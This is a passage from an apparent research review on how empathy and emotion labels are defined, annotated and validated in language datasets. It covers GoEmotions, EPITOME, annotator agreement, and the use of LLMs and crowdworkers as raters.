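The name of a construct tends to stay in use longer than its definition. *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses* (2019), which scores individual words, carefully defines its subject as empathic concern and personal distress, then shortens these to "empathy" and "distress" for conciseness. Anyone who uses the resulting word list without reading the paper will think it measures empathy in general.

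### Reviews of empathy in psychology

Cuff and colleagues collected 43 definitions of empathy by following references from key papers. They read only English sources and did not aim to be exhaustive, so their counts are a better guide to the range of definitions than to how common each kind is. By their classification, eight definitions are purely affective, six are purely cognitive and 17 include both. Eleven merge empathy with sympathy or leave the difference unclear. Eleven call empathy an ability or capacity, which suggests a stable trait, although the evidence they review shows that empathy also depends on the situation. For example, violent men infer their wives' thoughts and feelings less accurately than those of women they do not know.

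Cuff and colleagues themselves define empathy as an emotional response similar to what the observer believes the other person feels. The observer also has to recognise that the feeling comes from someone else. They define sympathy separately, as a feeling of concern *for* the other person, and place compassion and tenderness closer to sympathy than to empathy. By this definition, Batson's "empathy" adjectives mostly measure sympathy. Ben's accurate but unemotional reading of the hospital message would not count as empathy either. Cuff and colleagues recommend calling this kind of reading "empathic understanding".

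These distinctions can have practical consequences. Cuff and colleagues describe a study in which doctors read about an upset patient and chose between replies like "I understand how you feel" and "I feel sorry for you". The doctors who preferred the sympathetic reply used more hospital resources in their own practice. The study does not show that the preference caused the difference, but it is a reason not to give both replies the same label.

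A single empathy score may also not show why someone scored low. A person may fail to share a friend's sadness because they didn't notice it, or because they noticed it and felt nothing. Psychologists have therefore proposed separately measuring whether people identify an emotion and how far identifying it leads them to feel the same emotion.

Hall and Schwartz (2019) examined 393 studies from 2001 to 2013 and 96 from 2017 in *Empathy present and future*. Some studies didn't define empathy, and others gave definitions with one to six elements. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that the definition did not fully match the measure almost half the time. Most of the self-report questionnaires don't contain the word "empathy" in any item, and researchers call the result empathy when they total the scores.

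Hall and Schwartz conclude that for many purposes researchers should drop the word "empathy" and name the narrower thing they measured. In many cases, they see "no added theoretical or empirical value" in calling it empathy. Hall later warned that the general public's ideas of empathy may also differ from those of researchers, and that even friends may not share the same idea of it. This warning applies to crowd workers who have to rate "empathy" without a definition.

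For training labels, Hall and Schwartz's advice seems more useful than another attempt to define empathy correctly. A developer can check "identifies the writer's situation correctly" and "expresses concern" separately, and still combine them later. Narrower labels cost more to collect, and they can still be unclear. Cuff and colleagues, for instance, found that authors disagree about whether perspective-taking and cognitive empathy are the same thing. Psychologists haven't fully followed the advice either. *(State) empathy* (2025), a more recent review, finds that researchers frequently choose an empathy measure without considering which concept it captures.

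### Theories of emotion and lists of labels

Annotators for emotion datasets usually choose from a fixed list of emotions. Theories of emotion differ on how long the list should be and whether a list is the right format at all.

Paul Ekman argued that evolution gave humans a small number of basic emotions, each with its own facial expression. His list of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise is still common in language research. The best evidence for it came from Papua New Guinea, where around 1970 Ekman and Wallace Friesen told short stories to Fore people who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to pick the photograph of a face that fitted each story. Their choices mostly matched Western observers' choices, although they did not distinguish fearful faces from surprised ones. If Ekman is right, a short list of separate labels is reasonable, but evidence about faces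 does not show that written messages divide as neatly. People also write about many things that are not on the list. When researchers extended the news-essay dataset with Ekman's six labels, they added "hope" and "neutral".

Robert Plutchik proposed eight primary emotions in four opposing pairs: joy and sadness, trust and disgust, fear and anger, and surprise and anticipation. Each varies in intensity, so that annoyance, anger and rage are degrees of one emotion, and they can blend, as when joy and trust combine into love. The theory is attractive because it derives a large emotional vocabulary from a few elements. It supports merging labels such as "Angry" and "Furious", and it implies that annotators should be free to choose more than one emotion. The specific blends Plutchik proposed are more speculative than the idea that emotions vary in intensity.

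Dimensional theories replace the list with scales. James Russell's version places every feeling on two dimensions, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how activated the person is). The main argument for this account is that the same two dimensions keep appearing when people judge how similar emotion words are or rate their own feelings. People who report one unpleasant emotion also tend to report others, which would be odd if each emotion were an independent system. A dataset based on this account would store two numbers for each message, and "sad" or "calm" would name regions of the space. The drawback is that fear and anger end up close together because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, yet a helpline would want to respond to them very differently.

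Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner support a much longer list. Their 2017 study collected more than 800 people's reactions to 2,185 short videos and found 27 distinguishable kinds of emotional experience. Category names captured the reports better than valence and arousal did, which is evidence against reducing emotions to two dimensions. But the categories had no sharp boundaries. Anxiety blended gradually into fear, and fear into horror. Forcing annotators to choose between "anxiety" and "fear" would therefore create disagreement even if they all understood the message the same way. Cowen later worked on GoEmotions, which also has 27 emotions, though not the same ones. For example, gratitude is only in GoEmotions and awe is only in the video study, so the right list may depend on the material.

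In Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructionist account, the brain creates each instance of emotion by applying learned concepts to bodily sensations in a particular situation. She rejects the idea that anger or fear has a distinctive pattern in the face, the body or the brain. Her strongest argument is that angry people often don't scowl, people who are merely concentrating sometimes do, and studies of heart rate and similar responses have not found a pattern that reliably identifies each emotion. On this view, annotators apply their own concepts to a text rather than detect an emotion in it. Those concepts may vary with language and culture, so a dataset should record who the annotators were and how much context they saw. An "anger" label could still be a good measure of how a particular group of readers would categorise a message. Under Borsboom's causal definition of validity, it would be harder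 to defend as a measure of the writer's anger if no single attribute unites all the cases that people call anger.

### Empathy in language research

In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on empathy in language technology. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics for "empath" and found 90 papers, of which 69 studied empathy rather than just mentioning it. They added some work from other venues, then classified 48 papers by how each described and measured empathy, leaving out 14 entries to a competition that used a shared dataset. All of this work predates ChatGPT, so it concerns classifiers and earlier dialogue systems.

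Eight of the 48 papers gave no definition of empathy and no basis for inferring one. Some of these associated empathy with politeness and courtesy. Another ten only implied a definition through the task they set, typically to understand the user's emotion and "respond appropriately". Ten more described empathy vaguely or conflated it with something else, such as sympathy or emotion recognition. In total, 28 papers (58%) gave no clear account of what they were studying. Seventeen based their description on theory, and the remaining three described behaviours related to empathy without defining it.

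The measures were even narrower than the definitions. Nineteen papers used a single label or rating that covered only emotional empathy, and eight used a single rating without clearly describing what it meant. Eleven covered both emotional and cognitive empathy, but only eight of those had separate items for different aspects. Even papers with a good multi-part definition often used a single emotional rating. A few papers relied on shortcuts. One used conversations from two Reddit forums as empathetic text after checking a sample by hand, and another based its "empathetic language style" on a Myers-Briggs personality type.

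Lahnala and colleagues describe an empathetic reply that an emotional rating can miss. In a counselling conversation, a patient recovering from a heart attack says that pain during exercise is frightening, and the counsellor replies, "It reminds you of your heart attack." The reply contains no sympathy and names no emotion, but it shows that the counsellor has understood where the fear comes from. An annotator looking for warmth might well give it a low score. In research on ordinary conversation, too, empathetic listeners often respond to sadness or anger by asking a question rather than expressing a similar emotion. A model that learns to mirror the user's emotion would therefore imitate good listeners rather poorly.

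Lahnala and colleagues are also cautious about using Batson's scale on its own, because a reader may feel moved after reading a passage for reasons unrelated to understanding the person in it. Researchers try to control this in psychological experiments, for example by instructing participants to imagine how the person feels. They can also measure empathic accuracy by asking the person what they were thinking and feeling and comparing the answer with an observer's guess. Lahnala and colleagues knew of no language research that had used this method.

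Their own definition is also open to dispute. They treat sympathy, compassion and tenderness as forms of emotional empathy, whereas Cuff and colleagues, whom they cite repeatedly, separate all three from empathy. They acknowledge that other researchers will draw the lines differently. Their finding that most papers drew no clear line still stands, but researchers told to "define empathy properly" would not all do so in the same way.

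The review classified studies based on the text of each paper. One of the eight studies in the "no specification" group had familiarised its annotators with selected psychology papers and used psychologists to help unify their understanding, so its labels may be better than the classification suggests.

Some later work has improved. The comparison of empathy frameworks mentioned earlier, which tested large language models, broke empathy into many sub-components. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* treats differences in how datasets define empathy as a research topic in its own right. But single ratings remain common in research on current chatbots. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2025) reviewed 15 studies comparing the empathy of chatbots and clinicians, and only one used a validated scale. Eight used a single rating from 1 to 5, with labels such as "not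 empathetic" and "very empathetic", and only one scored cognitive and emotional empathy separately. These studies evaluated finished systems instead of building training data, and they come largely from a different field, so they don't show whether the kind of papers Lahnala and colleagues reviewed have improved. They do show that the much-publicised claim that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors rests mostly on ratings for which each rater had to decide what empathy meant.

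### What 17 papers reported about validity

Poor definitions are only part of the problem, because a well-defined label can still measure something else. *The Proxy Presumption* examined what evidence researchers offer that their measures work. The 17 papers that it coded are influential work from 2020 to 2025, and each received a "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven points:

| Evidence | Yes | Partial | No |
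|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Definition of the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Face or content validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Control of confounding variables | 0 | 14 | 3 |

The pattern is consistent with researchers mostly reporting the checks that are easiest to run. Calculating annotator agreement takes little extra work when a dataset has several annotators per text. Testing a label against an outcome (predictive validity, a form of criterion validity) requires data from outside the dataset. The only paper with a "yes" for predictive validity also had the only "yes" for convergent validity. It measured "conversational uptake", the degree to which teachers build on what students say, and linked its scores to outcomes such as satisfaction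 with the teaching.

The standards for a "yes" were strict. Convergent validity required agreement with a completely independent "gold-standard" measure of the same construct. Discriminant validity required an explicit test that the measure was distinct from nuisance variables, such as a near-zero correlation with document length. A study of solidarity on Twitter reported a low correlation with sentiment but received only a "partial" because it did not test nuisance variables systematically. The one "yes" for convergent validity, given to conversational uptake, may be generous, because the coding notes mention "indicators expected to track uptake", which sounds weaker than a gold standard.

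A "yes" means that a paper carried out a rigorous check, not that its measure passed. One of the 11 papers with a "yes" for reliability found that rewording the prompts changed its results. The table is best read as a record of what papers reported, and *The Proxy Presumption* says that it may undercount checks that researchers made but never published. It also acknowledges that three categories compress a wide range of practice, and that several judgements depend on where the coder sets the boundary, for example on what counts as an external outcome. It recommends that future work have independent raters code each paper twice and report their agreement. Without that, nobody knows how often another reader would have given the same codes, and coding one or two papers differently would matter in a sample of 17.

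The sample is also a poor guide to psychological labels. Eight of the 17 papers concern political ideology, political values or media bias. Only GoEmotions is about labelling emotions, and none is mainly about empathy.

The zero for discriminant validity may partly reflect how hard it is to test with text. *The Proxy Presumption* applies the test to the "gratitude" label in GoEmotions, using small embedding models. Length and style explained about 2% of the variance in the gratitude score, while a "topic" variable that summarises the words in each comment explained 78%. The paper calls the score "largely nuisance-recoverable". But people express gratitude with words such as "thanks", so a variable built from the words will pick up gratitude along with topic. The supposed nuisance variables alone predicted the human label with an AUC of 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), which suggests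 that they contained much of the construct, and a good measure of gratitude would therefore fail this test too. To show that a measure responds to something it shouldn't, researchers have to separate the words that express an emotion from the words that only indicate a subject.

*The Proxy Presumption* warns that two papers could both report a measure of "bias" while measuring different mixtures of the intended construct and nuisance factors. The paper calls this the jangle fallacy, but in Kelley's terms it is the jingle fallacy, because the two measures share a name.

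### Definitions in tests of language models

The largest of the reviews of language research, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers benchmarks rather than training data. Benchmarks are the standard tests that researchers use to compare language models. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out papers that clearly did not qualify, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445.

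Of the 445 benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, a higher share than Lahnala and colleagues found for empathy. However, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Benchmarks for alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people want) often had contested targets such as "harmlessness", which is also a label in preference data. Most benchmarks (61.2%) defined their target as a composite of several abilities. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each ability separately, though they accept that a combined measure can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

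About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence or argument that their benchmark had construct validity. This is a low bar, since a suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could be enough. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. At least 12.3% took all their test items from readily available datasets, which gives no assurance that the items represent what is being tested.

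Two reviewers checked this review's coding by independently coding a random 46 of the papers, a check that *The Proxy Presumption* lacks. Their mean agreement was 0.524 on a version of kappa that treats every answer as equally likely by chance. On a question with three possible answers, that corresponds to identical answers about 68% of the time. Even experts with a detailed codebook often disagreed about what a paper had defined or justified, so small differences between the percentages do not mean much. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at one of these conferences.

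Benchmarks influence which training data developers keep. If a developer chooses between two sets of empathy labels by comparing the resulting scores on an empathy benchmark, a benchmark that gives high scores to stock phrases will favour labels that do the same.

### From missing evidence to harmful labels

These counts show whether papers state a definition or report a test, but they don't establish that vague labels make a model worse. A missing definition may do little harm if annotators share an everyday understanding of the word. Most people probably agree well enough on "gratitude" without a guideline. Even with a precise definition, the labels can mostly reflect the length of the text. Researchers therefore have to examine the labels themselves, starting with whether annotators apply them consistently and can tell them apart. To measure the effect on a model, researchers need to train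 otherwise identical models on labels from different definitions and compare what the models do.

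## What annotation studies show about agreement and overlap between labels

Annotators can only agree about a label if they are answering the same question, and the best-known emotion and empathy datasets are based on quite different questions. For some, readers judged what a writer seemed to feel, while for others, writers reported their own feelings.

### How the main datasets got their labels

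Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected 58,009 short English comments from Reddit for *GoEmotions*. Their 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, had to identify the emotions that the writer expressed, choosing one or more from a list of 27 with definitions and examples. If they were not certain that a comment expressed any emotion, they had to choose "neutral", so that label covers comments they were unsure about as well as unemotional ones. Raters could also mark a comment as too unclear to label. They could not see who wrote a comment or which forum it came from.

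Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined if no two of the first three shared a label. At least two raters agreed on a label for 54,263 comments (94%), and researchers often train on these comments alone. Adding raters raised that figure, because it increased the number of pairs that could agree from three to ten. At least three raters agreed on a label for only 31% of the comments.

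EmpatheticDialogues has emotion labels for conversations and ratings of replies. According to *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, 810 crowd workers produced its 24,850 conversations. A speaker described a situation to fit one of 32 emotion words, and a listener replied without seeing the word. The emotion label therefore came before the text, so a conversation stays labeled "Furious" even if the speaker told a story that most readers would call mildly annoying. Separately, crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well the replies showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings.

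EPITOME contains 10,143 pairs of a post and a reply from Reddit's mental health forums and TalkLife, a peer-support platform. Eight freelancers with up to an hour of training rated how strongly each reply communicated emotional reactions (warmth, compassion or concern), interpretations (an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences) and explorations (attempts to find out more about them). Each reply had a single rater.

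On the news-reaction essays of Buechel, Buffone and colleagues, the labels are the writers' own ratings on Batson's scale. The label in each dataset thus describes something different:

| Dataset and label | Who supplied it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions: emotion | Readers | What the writer seems to express |
| EmpatheticDialogues: emotion | The prompt given to the speaker | The kind of situation the speaker had to describe |
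| EmpatheticDialogues: empathy | Readers | Whether the replies show understanding |
| EPITOME: three mechanisms | One trained reader | What the reply communicates |
| News-reaction essays: empathy | The writer | The writer's feelings after reading an article |

The difference matters when researchers try to clean up a dataset. Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *UPLME*, treat the scores on the news-reaction essays as noisy, on the grounds that crowdsourcing often produces incorrect labels. They adapted RoBERTa, the same small model that Öhman and Koufakou used for fear, to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Its predictions correlated with the writers' own scores at 0.58 on one test set and 0.63 on another. When the researchers shifted 30% of the training scores by three points, the model's uncertainty estimates were higher for the altered scores.

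That experiment shows the method can find artificial errors, but a score may be correct even if it can't be inferred from the essay. For example, someone can feel great tenderness for flood victims and still write a dry paragraph about drainage. Hasan and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which a large language model rescored the essays and the researchers chose between its score and the writer's for each essay. Wherever they chose the model's score, the label kept its name but recorded a reader's impression instead of the writer's feelings.

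### Which GoEmotions labels overlap

Demszky and colleagues tried to limit overlap when they drew up their list of emotions, then measured how much remained. For each emotion, they correlated each rater's choices with the average choices of the other raters on the same comments. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness. Frequency explains some of this, since admiration is 30 times as common as grief. But raters agreed fairly well on fear, despite its rarity, and fairly poorly on the common label annoyance, plausibly because the list also includes similar labels such as anger and disapproval.

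The correlations between labels fit that explanation. Annoyance and anger, joy and excitement, and nervousness and fear had strong positive correlations, and a cluster analysis placed emotions that differ mainly in intensity next to each other. Merging labels also made them easier to predict. A fine-tuned BERT, another small language model, reached an average F1 of 0.46 on the full list and 0.64 on six broad groups. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Some of that gain comes from having fewer options to confuse.

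Demszky and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the 27 emotions are "highly dissociable". They used principal preserved component analysis, which divides the ratings of each comment into two random halves and looks for combinations of labels that vary together across both halves. It found 27 such combinations, as many as there are labels, each with a p-value below 0.0000015. If anger and annoyance were exact synonyms and raters picked between them at random, it would have found only 26. The result is good evidence that no label is completely redundant. But a combination passes the test if agreement on it is reliably above zero across raters, so even weak agreement can pass if it is consistent.

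Averages over all raters also hide how differently individuals use the list of emotions. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) uses the 211,225 individual answers behind GoEmotions to compare each rater with others who judged the same comments. Most raters chose about as many labels as their colleagues, but those who chose the most gave nearly two more per comment. Raters still differed over particular pairs of neighbouring emotions after the researchers adjusted for how many labels each tended to choose, and the same person might often combine one pair but keep another separate. The labels on a comment therefore depend partly on which three raters judged it.

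### Mistakes, overlaps and blanks

A rater who marks "Thank you so much!" as grief has probably made a mistake. But if one rater marks "The bus is late again" as anger and another marks it as annoyance, there may be no mistake, because the two labels overlap by definition. More of the labels fit a comment when readers have no context for it, according to an analysis of GoEmotions by Yang and colleagues cited in *Emo Pillars* (2025).

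Correcting suspect labels may improve classifiers less than expected. When Öhman and Koufakou compared fear classifiers, they flagged suspect training labels in their emotion datasets, including GoEmotions, and revised them with the help of a large language model. Training on the revised labels did not consistently improve the classifiers across three runs. This suggests that fixable errors in the training labels were not what limited the classifiers' performance. The result is weaker evidence about how many labels were wrong, because the language model may have introduced new errors, and similar errors in the test labels could hide an improvement.

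In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Öhman and Koufakou, 2026), three research assistants labeled 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They read the whole book first and could give each passage up to three of Plutchik's eight emotions. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that can be used with more than two annotators, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. By conventional standards, labels with values this low are unusable.

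Much of the disagreement was partial. The two most active annotators entered the same emotion first for 42% of passages, but chose at least one emotion in common for 62%. Some of the remaining disagreement came from the list of emotions. For one passage, an annotator chose anticipation and fear, while another left the main field empty and wrote "pessimism" in a box for other emotions. Pessimism could well be a blend of anticipation and fear.

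The third annotator labelled only 184 passages and left most of the others blank, although there was an option for "no emotion". When the researchers counted every blank as a "no", this annotator's agreement with the other two (measured as F1) was about 0.08. On the 184 passages alone, it was between 0.38 and 0.39. These passages were evidently easier, since the other two annotators also agreed better with each other on them (0.49 instead of 0.38), so the higher figure does not represent agreement on the whole book.

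Öhman and colleagues then used the same annotations to distinguish labels that apply together from labels that annotators choose as alternatives. When one annotator chose anger, another chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, and each annotator also put both labels on the same passage more often than chance would predict. When one annotator chose fear, another chose anticipation about 1.5 times as often as usual, but each annotator put both labels on the same passage less often than chance would predict. Many passages therefore seem to express both anger and disgust, while fear and anticipation seem to be alternative readings of approaching danger. Letting annotators choose several labels handles the overlap between anger and disgust, but they would also need a guideline for labeling danger that has not yet arrived.

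Vote totals don't show whether one annotator chose two labels together or different annotators chose them separately. Suppose one annotator chooses fear and anticipation, a second chooses fear, and a third chooses "no emotion". Fear gets two votes and anticipation gets one. Those two labels get the same totals if two annotators choose only fear and the third chooses only anticipation, although the annotators are then giving competing interpretations.

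Vote shares still preserve more information than a yes-or-no label. Öhman and Koufakou trained BERT on the Hemingway labels in both forms. Macro-F1 was 0.616 with yes-or-no labels, where one annotator's choice was enough for a "yes", and 0.607 with vote shares weighted by the intensity that annotators reported. However, training on the weighted shares brought the model's probabilities noticeably closer to the actual division of votes (an error of 0.548 instead of 0.681). These figures come from a single training run on one book, so the small difference in F1 may be due to chance.

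Annotators can also agree that an emotion is present but disagree about its strength. In the social-media dataset BRIGHTER, for example, each emotion is rated from 0 to 3. Öhman and colleagues found that annotators disagreed much more about whether fear or anxiety was present than about whether anger was. Among annotators who thought an emotion was present, intensity ratings varied by a similar amount for every emotion. A clearer rule for when to call a text fearful would probably help more than a finer intensity scale.

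### Experts, crowdworkers and models on empathy

Empathy labels usually depend on the judgement of an outside reader, so it matters who that reader is. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compares three experts, crowdworkers and three large language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Fifty of the conversations came from EmpatheticDialogues and fifty from the Reddit part of EPITOME.

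Another fifty came from Perceived Empathy, in which one person recorded a description of a personal situation and a stranger wrote a reply. Annotators rated the reply on nine scales, which covered how far it would make the person feel understood, validated or cared for, how much support and advice it gave, and how much effort went into it. The last fifty came from Lend an Ear, a set of longer chats about problems at work. Its six scales cover what a supporter should do, such as asking questions and paraphrasing, and what they should avoid, such as giving unsolicited advice or dismissing the other person's feelings.

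The study measures agreement with a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. The median across the 21 components was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. Individual components varied widely:

| Component | Expert with expert | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
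|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Empathy (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
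| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most on behaviour that is visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice, and less on whether a reply showed understanding, the cognitive side of empathy. Gemini's median agreement with the experts was good, but its ratings of dismissive replies barely agreed with theirs. A developer who used such a model to filter training conversations could keep many replies that dismiss people's feelings.

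The comparison is slightly generous to the model. Each expert's agreement was with one other expert at a time, but Gemini's was with the median of all three, which is steadier than any individual's ratings. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and the experts correlate at 0.58 with each other, an equally good fourth expert would correlate with the average of the three at

0.58 / √((1 + 2 × 0.58) / 3) ≈ 0.68

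By that standard, Gemini's 0.60 is close to expert level but below it. Its prompt also included three examples from each dataset with expert scores, which showed it the experts' standards. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and one had trained with another, so experts from elsewhere might agree less. But the three worked from brief instructions and might have agreed more after proper training on a detailed guideline.

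Good agreement did not guarantee that the components were distinct. Experts' average agreement was highest in Perceived Empathy (0.60), yet eight of its nine components had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means that the other components predicted more than 90% of each one's variance. "Validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" may well be a jangle, meaning different names for almost the same judgement. All three EmpatheticDialogues ratings also had factors above 10, but one of them is fluency, which is not part of empathy. A halo effect, like the one in Thorndike's ratings of teachers, seems a better explanation there than overlapping definitions.

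Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the other three saw validation, encouragement to say more, or understanding. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts disagreed in this way.

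It is unclear whether experts or crowdworkers give better ratings. On six of the Perceived Empathy components, crowdworkers agreed more closely than experts did with the recipients of the replies (median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11). The researchers suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar. It is also possible that the experts were rating skill in supportive communication, and that a skilful reply may not always make the recipient feel understood.

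Agreement among models cannot replace any of these comparisons. In *Multi-Source Emotion Annotation in Children's Language*, Said and Villaneau studied interviews with French-speaking children about the roles of parents, where feelings are often implicit. A statistical method that infers each annotator's accuracy from patterns of agreement estimated that GPT-5.2 was 90.7% accurate at identifying whether a passage was positive or negative, but its accuracy against expert labels on 500 passages was 71.0%. When several models make the same mistake, this kind of method can count their shared answer as correct.

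### When a patient's question calls for empathy

An annotator can also judge whether empathy is appropriate before anyone has written a reply. Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, had two annotators do this for 1,296 questions from patients. They decided separately whether a reply should express warmth or concern, and whether it should show an understanding of the patient's feelings or circumstances. The researchers chose annotators without medical training because patients, not doctors, will judge how empathetic a reply is.

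After three rounds of training on other questions, the annotators reached an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Understanding was again the harder component. Its kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.52 for warmth, and the annotators disagreed on 31% of the questions about understanding and 24% of those about warmth.

The first author reviewed 50 disputed cases of implied distress and judged that more than half could reasonably be read either as implying distress or as purely factual questions. For example, a female annotator saw distressing uncertainty in a question about pain and the menstrual cycle, while her male colleague saw a request for a diagnosis. With only two annotators, it is impossible to tell whether gender influenced their readings.

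Other disagreements had a right answer. GPT-4o marked 100 questions as describing serious symptoms when the annotators had not. In a sample of 25, the researchers agreed with GPT-4o in 40% of cases, including one about complications after a liver transplant. In 44%, GPT-4o had wrongly marked vivid but minor symptoms as serious, and the remaining 16% were borderline. A doctor could have corrected many of these labels, but medical knowledge would not resolve the question about the menstrual cycle.

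Randhawa and colleagues also trained RoBERTa classifiers, which reached an F1 of 0.92 for warmth and 0.87 for understanding. They trained and tested these classifiers only on questions where both annotators agreed, so the scores don't measure performance on the remaining quarter to third of questions, where a system would most need help.

### Asking the writer

When writers label their own emotions, the labels don't depend on a reader's guess. Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, gathered more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which writers name their own emotion, usually after "I feel" or "I am". They hid the emotion words, of which there were 251 different ones, and asked 14 language models, from RoBERTa to GPT-4o, to fill them in. Without examples, no model recovered more than 32% of the exact words. GPT-4o reached 36% when its prompt included four similar posts.

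The labels come from the writers themselves, who have better access to their feelings than any annotator and did not have to choose from a short list. The posts average 259 words, which gives far more context than a typical GoEmotions comment. But writers do not all use words in the same way, and a model that answers "grateful" when the writer put "thankful" is wrong only in a narrow sense. The researchers therefore compared the words' associations with Plutchik's eight emotions and with positive and negative sentiment as well. By this more forgiving standard, GPT-4o still matched only 39% of the time without examples and 44% with them. Because the dataset was built by searching for set phrases, it also leaves out people who feel something without naming it and includes some who named a feeling casually.

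The researchers then took 213 posts on which GPT-4o's word and the writer's differed by the forgiving standard, and showed both words to three emotion experts without saying which was which. A majority preferred the writer's word for 89 posts, preferred the model's for 97, and found the two equally good for five. There was no majority for the other 22. Agreement among the experts was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several annotators) of 0.21.

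The rest of a post probably often fits several feelings, so more than one word seems plausible to a reader. That is a more likely explanation than the model knowing the writers' feelings better than they did. For the same reason, a model trained on self-reports has to predict some feelings that the text gives no sign of. That may be acceptable in research on how people feel, where errors can average out. Labels for what the message conveys may suit a chatbot better, because it has only the message to go on.

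### Error or difference of view

Researchers differ on how to treat disagreement between annotators. Hasan and colleagues take the more traditional position that a text has a correct score and departures from it are noise. Majority voting, still the most common way to settle disagreements, rests on a similar assumption. There is a good case for this assumption when annotators disagree about facts. For example, the annotators who missed how serious the transplant complications were made a factual mistake, which doesn't reflect a different view of empathy. Some annotators are also careless, and a developer who keeps careless answers in the data as if they were perspectives will train a model to imitate them.

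Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that researchers should not assume that variation in human labels is error. In Öhman and colleagues' summary of her argument, the usual evaluation methods assume one correct label even where people's answers vary systematically. Majority voting can also produce results that no annotator would accept. If one annotator chooses fear and sadness, another fear and anger, and a third sadness and anger, each emotion gets two votes out of three, so the stored label contains all three emotions.

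In the same year, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished two purposes of annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own judgement, and the spread of answers is part of the result. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies a single definition, so disagreement means someone misapplied the definition or the definition is unclear. Öhman and Koufakou cite this work for the point that the two approaches legitimately produce different distributions of labels. A developer who wants to know how many readers would find a reply cold needs descriptive labels, while one who enforces a written policy needs prescriptive ones. GoEmotions falls between the two, because its raters received definitions but had to rely heavily on their own reading of very short texts. Low agreement on nervousness could therefore mean that raters misapplied the definition or that they interpreted the comments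 differently.

Showing annotators the same texts again some weeks later would help distinguish random slips from stable differences between annotators. If two annotators share a view and differ only through random slips, they should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. If each repeats 95% of their own answers but they agree with each other on only 70%, random slips cannot explain the gap, so there is a stable difference between them. If each also repeats only 70% of their own answers, there is no sign of a stable difference, and they are probably guessing because the question or the text is unclear.

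A stable difference can still come from an ambiguous word. One annotator may always take "empathetic" to mean warm, while another takes it to mean perceptive. A researcher could test for this by having both annotators rate warmth and perceptiveness separately. If they agree on those ratings and disagree only about "empathetic", the label was ambiguous, and using the two separate labels would remove the disagreement. If they accept the same definition of warmth and still disagree about whether a particular reply is warm, they probably see the reply differently. The evidence for a real difference of view would be stronger if the disagreement correlated with a characteristic of the annotators, such as age or culture, and appeared again with new annotators and texts.

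A stricter guideline may raise agreement without improving the labels, as with the stock-phrase guideline. Researchers would therefore need to check whether the new labels predict recipients' ratings better than the old ones. Most of these tests require each annotator's answers, with a stable identifier and a record of whether a blank meant "no emotion" or no answer. Researchers cannot run those tests on a dataset with one rating per text, such as EPITOME, without new annotation.

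## What happens when a model trained on one dataset is applied to another

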